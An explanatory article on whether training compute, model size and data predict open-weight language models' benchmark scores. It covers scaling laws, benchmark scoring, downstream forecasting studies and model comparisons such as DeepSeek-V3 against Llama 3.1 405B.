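# Do compute and data predict the benchmark scores of open-weight language models, and when does training method matter more?

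## Parameters, tokens, compute and benchmark scores

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers often also publish the model's size and the amount of text it processed in training, which are enough to roughly estimate how much computation the training took. Other people then run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and rank it by its score. Can you predict which of two open-weight models will score higher from their size, data and compute?

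A language model trained with more compute usually scores higher on benchmarks than one trained with less, if the same developer trained both in the same way. Compute predicts scores much less reliably across developers, and working out how much less requires defining some terms.

### Size, data and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a model's size, N, is the number of parameters it has. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The training recipe is everything else about how a developer trains a model: the choice of text, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the later stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of general text. The result is a base model. Post-training then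 trains the base model on instructions, human preferences or reasoning tasks, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour.

The standard estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice that. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole of training

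C ≈ 6 × N × D

floating-point operations (FLOP). The estimate leaves out some costs that grow with the length of the text, but it holds up well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 series, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives the same figure.

Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in that series, has eight billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which makes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is the same size, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts its training data at 36 trillion tokens, which makes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 times as much compute. The Qwen team ran both base models through the same tests, and Qwen3-8B scored much higher, with 76.9% against 66.6% on the knowledge test MMLU. We can't tell from this pair whether the extra compute caused the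 gap, because the content of the training data may also have helped. Qwen3's data included textbooks and question-and-answer material that earlier Qwen models had written, and one training stage of about 5 trillion tokens focused more on science, code and reasoning.

Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, but it selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so only 22 billion parameters are active. The N in the compute formula has to be the active count, so this model took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than the 6.9 × 10²⁴ of the dense Qwen3-32B, which trained on the same amount of text. It still scored higher on MMLU, 87.8% against 83.6%,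 though not on every test. The parameters that are inactive for a given token evidently still contribute to performance, and C alone does not account for them.

### The scaling laws for loss

The early studies of scale measured held-out loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it never saw in training, and did not try to predict test scores. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. The exponents were small, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%. The model's shape hardly mattered at a fixed size. They recommended using extra compute mostly to train larger models, so that ten times the compute would go to a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

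Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss and the other letters are constants to estimate. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, since nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. With C fixed, shrinking one penalty enlarges the other, so there must be a best split. Three ways of estimating it all came out close to equal growth: double the model, double the tokens. Their projections give a 1-billion-parameter model about 20 billion tokens and a 10-billion one about 205 billion, hence the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

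Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

In a direct test of the rule, Chinchilla was trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. This is a single pair of models, and Chinchilla also had a different optimiser and a slightly different mix of text, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of parameters and tokens.

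Some researchers have since doubted the rule, partly because one of the three estimates fitted poorly with the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-fitted that estimate. Even with five runs that its main analysis drops, it got 25.6 tokens per parameter, which is consistent with the rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) then found that the parameter counts in the original paper did not match the architectures listed beside them, with errors of up to 15.2%. It re-fitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. It also distorted the counts deliberately and found that, overall, the result held up under sizeable errors. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant as compute grew, whereas adding a fixed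 amount to each count made the ratio change with compute.

All of this work reuses the original training runs, though, so it doesn't show whether 20 tokens per parameter is right for other data. Meta's engineers fitted results from experiments on their own text and estimated that the largest Llama 3 model should have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

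### Over-training

The rule of 20 minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers over-train them, using many more tokens than is optimal for the training compute. For 8 billion parameters, the rule gives 160 billion tokens, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) puts the optimum at about 200 billion. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, and Qwen3-8B on 4,500 per parameter. According to the same overview, the 8B and 70B Llama models were still improving steadily at 15 trillion tokens.

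Under the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the compute used for Llama 3 8B would have gone to a model of about 77 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla in size. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, extrapolated far beyond the runs it was fitted to, gives the 8B model a loss only a few hundredths higher, on a total of roughly 1.9. The smaller model needs about a tenth of the computation per token in use, which helps explain why developers accept the higher loss. Anyone predicting benchmark scores can therefore no longer infer training compute from a model's size.

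### From answers to scores

To score a model on a benchmark, a program gives it each question, often after a few worked examples, compares the reply with the known answer and reports the share that match. This method is fairly crude, and details of the set-up can change the scores a good deal. Hugging Face, a company that ran a public ranking of open-weight models, explains in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that its old version of the maths test GSM8K cut off answers at a colon, so some capable models scored zero.

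These are the benchmarks that studies of open-weight models use most:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam-like questions in 57 subjects | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder, corrected MMLU with ten options and more reasoning | 10% |
| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry questions at PhD level | 25% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | about 0 |
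| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from high-school competitions | about 0 |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks in logic, arithmetic and language | varies by task |
| MuSR | Puzzles about 1,000 words long, such as murder mysteries | varies by task |
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions, such as including a given keyword | treated as 0 |

Guessing distorts comparisons between tests. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that scores 52% on a test with two options per question and 0% on one with free answers, against a rival with 40% and 10%. The first model has the higher plain average, 26% to 25%, although it has shown almost no ability, since guessing alone would earn about 50% on the first test. The usual correction subtracts the guessing score g from the raw score s and rescales the result, (s − g)/(1 − g), so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score remains 1. On MMLU-Pro,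 this lowers Llama 3 8B from 35.4% to 28% and Qwen3-8B from 56.7% to 52%.

Statistical studies often also convert a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Scores cannot pass 100%, so each tenfold increase in compute must add fewer points near the top, and it adds few near the bottom too. Scores plotted against the logarithm of compute therefore form an S-shaped curve. Log-odds turn this curve into something close to a line, which is far easier to fit. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses log-odds of guess-corrected scores for this reason. The scale stretches both ends. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75. The corrected MMLU-Pro scores of the two 8B models differ by about 1.0 on this scale. Log-odds are undefined for a model that does no better than guessing,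 which makes very hard tests awkward to study this way.

Differences in log-odds are hard to interpret, so researchers often translate a difference between recipes into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute a reference recipe would need to reach the same score. Mertens and colleagues use a regression to estimate a multiplier of 7.5 for the progress shared across the field between early 2023 and late 2024. This means that a developer with typical early-2023 methods would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match what typical late-2024 methods achieved on MMLU-Pro.

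Simpler comparisons also give compute multipliers. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) that its 3-billion-parameter model beat one from Liquid AI on multilingual tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Such a multiplier applies only to the tests and models compared. It can also be large when the scores differ by only a few points, if scores rise slowly with compute.

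### Predicting loss is not predicting scores

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws forecast loss, but Meta's engineers wanted to forecast the 405B model's test scores before training it. They first trained small models on the planned mix of text, using at most 10²² FLOP each, and fitted a line from compute to the log-probability that a model gives the correct answer. They then fitted an S-curve from that log-probability to the share of questions answered correctly, adding older Llama 2 models to the data. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, was only slightly too low, even though the 405B model used several thousand times as much compute as the largest of the small models.

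That forecast mostly covered models trained with one recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from thousands of models and cites several earlier studies in which benchmark results track pretraining loss only weakly. In its data, base models trained with more compute sometimes score below base models trained with less.

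Qwen3-8B was trained on 21 trillion more tokens than Llama 3 8B, which Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts would lower the loss by less than 0.02, or about 1%. On GSM8K, the Qwen team measured 89.8% for Qwen3-8B and 55.3% for Llama 3 8B. A small drop in loss can sometimes accompany a large rise in score, but most of this gap probably comes from the training recipe, perhaps including training data that resembles the test. Post-training can also change scores without any change in pretraining compute. Meta reports 84.5% on GSM8K for the post-trained version of its 8B model, though with a different prompt, but its MMLU score of 69.4% is less than three points above the Qwen team's figure for the base model.

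## One training recipe at increasing scale

Scale is most likely to predict scores when one developer keeps the training recipe fixed and varies only the model's size (N) and the amount of training text (D). Any pattern in the scores must then come from N and D, apart from random variation between runs. Forecasts made this way are often accurate to within a few points, but only on some benchmarks and over a limited range of compute.

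### From compute straight to accuracy

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. The architecture and optimiser stayed the same throughout. In the main series so did the text, which was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% a dataset of mathematical reasoning. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, accuracy on each benchmark closely followed

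−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score (corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. With each tenfold increase, a model that scores 6% would rise to 25%, 50%, 71% and then 84%, so the curve has the S-shape that log-odds are meant to straighten. Unlike the laws for loss, this one has no floor, so a model with unlimited compute would score 100%. That can't be quite right for benchmarks with mislabelled questions, and the Apple team also offers a version with a lower ceiling.

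To test the law, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Over twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible curve with six constants had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points, but each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks, so the exact formula probably doesn't matter much over this range of compute.

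Krajewski and colleagues also tried Meta's two-step method, which first predicts the log-probability of the correct answer and then uses it to predict the benchmark score. Its average relative error was 6.4% or 6.7%, depending on the curve used for the second step, compared with 2.0% for the direct law. The direct law's error over all twelve benchmarks was 4.7%, so this comparison presumably covers fewer or easier tests. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to the second step amplifying any error in the first. On ARC Challenge, one two-step version fitted the smaller models better than the six-constant curve did but forecast the larger ones less accurately.

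Meta's own forecast for ARC Challenge did well even though it extrapolated much further, but it relied on the older Llama 2 models to fit the second step at high scores. A developer training its first series would have no such models.

For models with other ratios of tokens to parameters, the Apple team replaced the single term with two:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They held out all runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and all runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. The law's average error on those runs was 1.8 points. It therefore works for moderately over-trained models, but nobody has shown that it works for models as over-trained as Llama 3 8B.

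### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A factor of 6.7 is not much help to a developer who wants to forecast a model's scores from models trained with far less compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how large a gap in compute a forecast can span. They used Pythia, a family of open-weight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Pythia's developers also released copies saved partway through training, so the family covers about five orders of magnitude of compute.

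The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K many times each. This gave an estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The researchers treated the finished 12B model, with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP, as unknown. They fitted the law

−ln(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

to the models below some limit on compute, forecast the 12B model, then raised the limit and repeated the exercise.

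With one or a hundred attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the largest model in the fit had about a hundredth of the target's compute. Training a 120-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would take that much. With 10,000 attempts, the threshold was about a thirtieth. Even the reliable forecasts were fairly imprecise. For one or a hundred attempts, the error levelled off at about 10% of −ln(pass@k), so if a model solved 5% of problems, a typical forecast might be 3.7% or 6.7%.

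Splitting compute into N and D produced a law that fit the fitted models more closely. It also became reliable a little sooner, when the largest fitted model was 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude below the target. But its forecast for the 12B model was hardly better, with slightly lower error for small k and no advantage for large k. A closer fit to models trained with little compute is evidently weak evidence of a better forecast for a model trained with much more.

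Schaeffer and colleagues also prove how the two laws are related. Write the part of −ln(pass@k) that training can reduce as A/N^β + B/D^γ, and fix compute at 6ND. The best split is the one where βA/N^β equals γB/D^γ, because moving compute either way then gains nothing. Substituting that split back in leaves a single term that shrinks in proportion to

C^(−βγ/(β+γ))

So a law based on compute alone is exact for a developer who always splits compute optimally between model size and training data. With any other split, the model does worse than the law predicts. Developers sometimes choose such a split on purpose, as with over-trained models such as Llama 3 8B.

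The smallest models are also a poor basis for prediction because they are hard to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They tried many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They could see no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per model size, but one was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Larger models were easier to tune, with 28.1% of random combinations coming close to the best loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 7.9% at 4 million. A developer who uses the same settings at every size can therefore mistake bad tuning for an effect of scale. Krajewski's group tuned the learning rate on a small model and used a standard method to transfer it to the others.

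### Why the wrong options matter

Most of the benchmarks in these studies are multiple-choice tests, whose scores depend on more than the probability a model assigns to the right answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed how the link with compute weakens as probabilities are converted into scores.

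The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model assigns to the right option, out of everything it could have written next. Exponentiating turns this into an ordinary probability. The program then divides by the total probability of all the options on offer, which gives the right option's share. Finally, the model gets the mark if the right option has a larger share than every other option. An invented question with four options shows what can go wrong:

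| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Right option's share | 50% | 33% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right option ten times the probability that the smaller model does, but still answers incorrectly because the probability of one wrong option rose even more. It may have learned what kind of phrase belongs there before learning which phrase is correct. Predicting whether a model will answer correctly therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

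The researchers tested this on five families of open-weight models and twelve benchmarks. Within each family, they calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, since it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing by the total probability of the available options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Giving partial credit with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities assigned to the options are from a perfect answer, did not restore the correlation.

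ARC Challenge is also one of the benchmarks that the Apple team forecast best, with an error of 0.7 points. Both results can hold because one concerns single questions and the other concerns an average over many. If some questions flip from right to wrong as compute grows while others flip from wrong to right, much of the noise cancels in the average. The average becomes hard to forecast when many questions share a tempting kind of wrong answer.

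### Benchmarks that do not track compute

The Apple study used twelve popular benchmarks, and scores on a wider selection look much less orderly. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) found a clear trend across 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters when it averaged over many tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from that experiment individually. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores rose linearly as loss fell on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

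That 39% is not a general success rate for scaling laws, because most of the models were small by current standards, and a model that can only guess at a task will show no trend on it. The Apple team excluded near-chance runs before fitting, which removes much of this irregularity.

Scores on the same task can also follow different trends in two experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared the 104 models with a second set, which ranged from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first set but followed a clean scaling law in the second. Among other differences, the first experiment used fewer answer options per question. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the second set showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend was easier to see in the first set, which covered a wider range.

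*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also found a problem with BoolQ. The paper screened eleven benchmarks for ones that could tell better small models from worse ones, using models trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and kept eight on which accuracy clearly rose with compute. On BoolQ, accuracy fell as compute grew. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, accuracy was still only 50.8% at 10²⁰ FLOP, and random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on COPA improved, but the paper dropped it too because it has only 100 questions, which gave each score a standard error of 4.8 points.

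These results average over ten kinds of model, with one run per configuration. Nine of the ten are diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right, so the averages may not carry over exactly to ordinary models. WinoGrande scores do rise above chance at larger scale. In the Apple study, the absolute and relative errors on WinoGrande imply that the models above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP scored about 73%. A developer who had tested only models below 10²⁰ FLOP would have had no basis for forecasting that score.

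### Comparing models from different developers

When scores fit a law closely within one recipe, the developer can reasonably use it to forecast the scores of a somewhat larger model of the same kind, but the fit doesn't justify applying the same constants to another developer's models. Krajewski and colleagues showed this by training a second series of models on C4, an older collection of web text, with the architecture and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter unchanged. The same formula fitted well on eight general benchmarks, but the C4 models did no better than chance on the mathematics and code tests.

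The contrast is even greater on GSM8K, where the law that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to all the Pythia models levels off at about 14% for a single attempt per problem, however much compute is added. The Apple models above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a range that includes the compute of the largest Pythia model, scored roughly 58%, judging by their reported errors. This is slightly above the 55.3% that the Qwen team measured for Llama 3 8B, which used about 19 times as much compute as the largest Apple model. The three teams set up the test differently, but the gap with Pythia is so large that it must come mostly from the recipe, most likely from the mathematical reasoning data. The fitted law described the Pythia models reasonably well, but its ceiling was a result of their recipe.

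The type of model, as well as the data, affects how well a model performs for a given amount of compute. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion models on the same text, and the loss of each kind closely followed its own power law. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the ordinary model averaged 44.5% on the eight benchmarks and the standard diffusion model 40.9%. The diffusion model needed 12.8 times the compute to match an ordinary model's loss, but only about three times to match its benchmark scores, since an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP already averaged 40.5%. The second figure is rough because it relies on one run of each model.

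Comparing developers' models on loss instead of compute may not avoid these problems if the models were trained on different data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities even when their size, architecture and hyperparameters differ, but only if they were trained on the same data. Otherwise, the result can depend on the text used to measure the loss. In Lourie and colleagues' analysis, models trained on C4 and on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to score much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, changing the text reversed which training set looked better.

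## Four comparisons of a smaller model with a larger one

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, thinks size and compute are becoming poor guides to a model's performance. In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that small new models now routinely outperform much larger old ones. She had already used much of this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) to oppose laws that single out AI models whose training compute exceeds a fixed number.

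Four such pairs only partly support her view. The model that clearly used less compute also clearly scored higher in just one pair, and that model, DeepSeek-V3, has more total parameters than the other model.

### Hooker's argument

Hooker accepts that scaling has worked, and she calls increasing size the least risky way to improve models further. But she argues that the performance gained from a unit of compute varies with the architecture, data and optimisation, all of which have been improving quickly. If so, the same number of FLOP produced a much better model in 2024 than in 2022, and you can't judge a model from its training compute without knowing when and how its developer trained it.

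She points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Aya 23 8B, from her own lab, outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. To show that these cases aren't isolated, she plotted two years of submissions to Hugging Face's public ranking. The best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%, and more and more of the larger models scored below the best small one.

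The chart does not establish Dubach's (2026) conclusion, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, that compact models consistently beat their predecessors. The chart compares each large model with the best of all the small ones. Anyone could submit a model, including people who had tuned theirs on material much like the tests. With that many entries, the best small model would beat many mediocre large ones even if size helped a lot on average.

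The chart also sorts models by parameter count and leaves out how much text they were trained on. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* points out that when developers over-train, compute can grow while model size stays the same. Llama 3 70B is the same size as Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on about 7.5 times as many tokens. Some of the progress of small models therefore comes from more training data and compute.

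*The changing space of optimization*, the slides of a 2025 lecture by Hooker, gives several reasons why compute should predict less than it used to. One is better data. Hooker and her colleagues trained a language model on as little as 30% of a dataset, carefully chosen, and it outperformed one trained on all of it. Another is that most of a trained network's weights (its parameters) seem to contribute little. Removing 90% of them from ResNet-50, an image classifier, lowered its performance by only about 3%, and in related experiments the losses were mainly on rare examples. Hooker infers that developers who scale up are spending enormous resources on a small set of unusual cases.

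The data result bears directly on whether training recipes can replace compute. The result on removed weights is weaker evidence, because a network may need some weights during training that it can do without afterwards. Rare cases may also matter more for benchmarks than for ordinary text, since a test of obscure facts consists almost entirely of them.

According to the same slides, the largest models rank higher in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The highest-ranked model of known size had 685 billion parameters. But the slides also include a counterexample: Cohere's Aya Expanse, with 32 billion parameters, beat Llama 3.1 405B on a private leaderboard run by the company Scale. Scale doesn't release the questions, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. However, Aya Expanse specialises in multilingual text, and how well a small model performs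 against a larger one depends heavily on the benchmark.

### The pairs by parameters and by compute

Hooker gives no scores for her two main pairs. The table below covers those pairs and two further comparisons: Llama 3 8B with Llama 2 70B, and DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3 8B is listed only once, above the two larger models it is compared with.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (base model) |
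|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | May 2024 | 8 billion | undisclosed | unknown | – |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | about 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.1% |
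| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 84.4% |

DeepSeek measured the last two scores the same way for both models. The other three come from different teams, so gaps of two or three points between them don't mean much.

Cohere has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Aya 23 8B, so outsiders can't tell whether the model took less compute than BLOOM. The two would have used equal compute if Aya was trained on about 8 trillion tokens. That number is high but possible, since Meta had used 15 trillion for a model of the same size a month earlier. Aya has also had post-training, so comparing it with BLOOM, a base model, is not like for like.

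BLOOM was easy to beat for its size. Its developers trained it on about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. (The run began in March 2022, just before their paper came out.) By their formula, an 8-billion-parameter model would match BLOOM's loss after about 3.7 trillion tokens, using less than half of BLOOM's compute. The formula has no term for the training recipe, yet it predicts that a much smaller model could beat BLOOM with less compute. The smaller model's win is therefore better evidence that BLOOM's developers split their compute poorly between size and data than that scale has become less valuable.

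Llama 3 8B scores nearly as high on MMLU as Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The 8B model was trained on 7.5 times as much text, so the two used nearly the same compute. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of about 1.95 for the 8B model and 1.92 for the 70B model, so the 70B model's slight lead is about what one would expect.

Falcon 180B used more than five times the compute of Llama 3 8B, and its base model scores a few points higher on MMLU. Hooker writes that far smaller models easily outperform Falcon 180B, but she doesn't say on which tests. She may mean the post-trained versions, since Meta's post-training greatly raised its 8B model's scores on some tests, including GSM8K. Falcon 180B scored only a point or two higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, despite using 4.5 times as much compute. This may be partly because Falcon's training text was mostly filtered web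 pages.

DeepSeek-V3 used about 11.5 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher on most tests, so this is still a case of a smaller model beating a larger one when size is measured by compute. DeepSeek-V3 has fewer parameters than Llama 3.1 405B only if you count just the active ones.

In every pair, the model that is smaller or took less compute to train is also newer, by between five months and almost two years. Mertens and colleagues estimate a 7.5-fold compute multiplier from shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024. If that progress was steady, it would account for a factor of roughly 2 over the seven months between Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B, a good part of the gap between them. Over the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, it would account for a factor of roughly 1.6, leaving most of the 11.5-fold difference in training compute unexplained.

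### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

Stronger open-weight models have long since replaced both of these, but the pair is still worth comparing because both developers published so much about their training. DeepSeek (2024) tested the two base models with its own evaluation software and identical settings. The same evaluation included Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which is a useful third case.

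| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 72 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Held-out loss (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| BBH | 87.5 | 82.9 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | 89.3 | 83.5 | 88.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
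| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 90.1 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| HellaSwag | 88.9 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

DeepSeek reports 31 tests and treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties. DeepSeek-V3 wins 20, Llama wins 5, and 6 are ties.

A developer testing its own model against a rival's can choose some settings that favor its own. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, DeepSeek compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of letting the models reason first, although the test was designed to reward reasoning. That choice could have changed the gap. But the lead on mathematics and code appears on many tests, so the choice of settings is unlikely to explain all of it.

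The compute estimate is plausible too. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 chip-hours of pretraining. At 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which makes each operation faster but doesn't change the number of operations, so it helps explain the low price but not the gap in FLOP.

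DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.576 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It covers the final training run and post-training, but excludes all earlier research and experiments. The compute counts for DeepSeek (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Llama also exclude earlier work, so the 11.5-fold difference in compute is between the final runs only.

### How a mixture of experts saves compute

Nearly all language models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. In a large dense model, the feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and every token passes through all of them.

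DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. In all but the first three, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 much smaller ones, the experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. For the other 256, a router makes a choice:

1. It compares the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents the token at that point) with a stored vector for each expert, which gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
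2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It rescales those eight scores so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights.

The layer's output is then

h = u + S(u) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u)

where u is the token's vector, S is the shared expert, Eᵢ are the eight chosen experts and gᵢ are their weights. The other 248 experts do no work on this token, so they cost nothing in the forward or backward pass.

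DeepSeek's model took less compute to train because each token uses only a small part of it. The layer sizes that DeepSeek gives imply about 44 million parameters per expert, so 257 experts in each of 58 layers hold about 656 billion, nearly the whole model. A token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters. Attention, the first three layers and the vocabulary add about 14 billion that every token uses, for a total of 37 billion. At six operations per active parameter, training takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, compared with 2.4 × 10¹² for Llama 3.1 405B. The two models processed almost the same number of tokens, so the difference in compute per token accounts for nearly all of the difference in total compute.

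The saving applies to arithmetic, not memory. Running DeepSeek-V3 requires storing all 671 billion parameters, because computing the next token may involve any of them.

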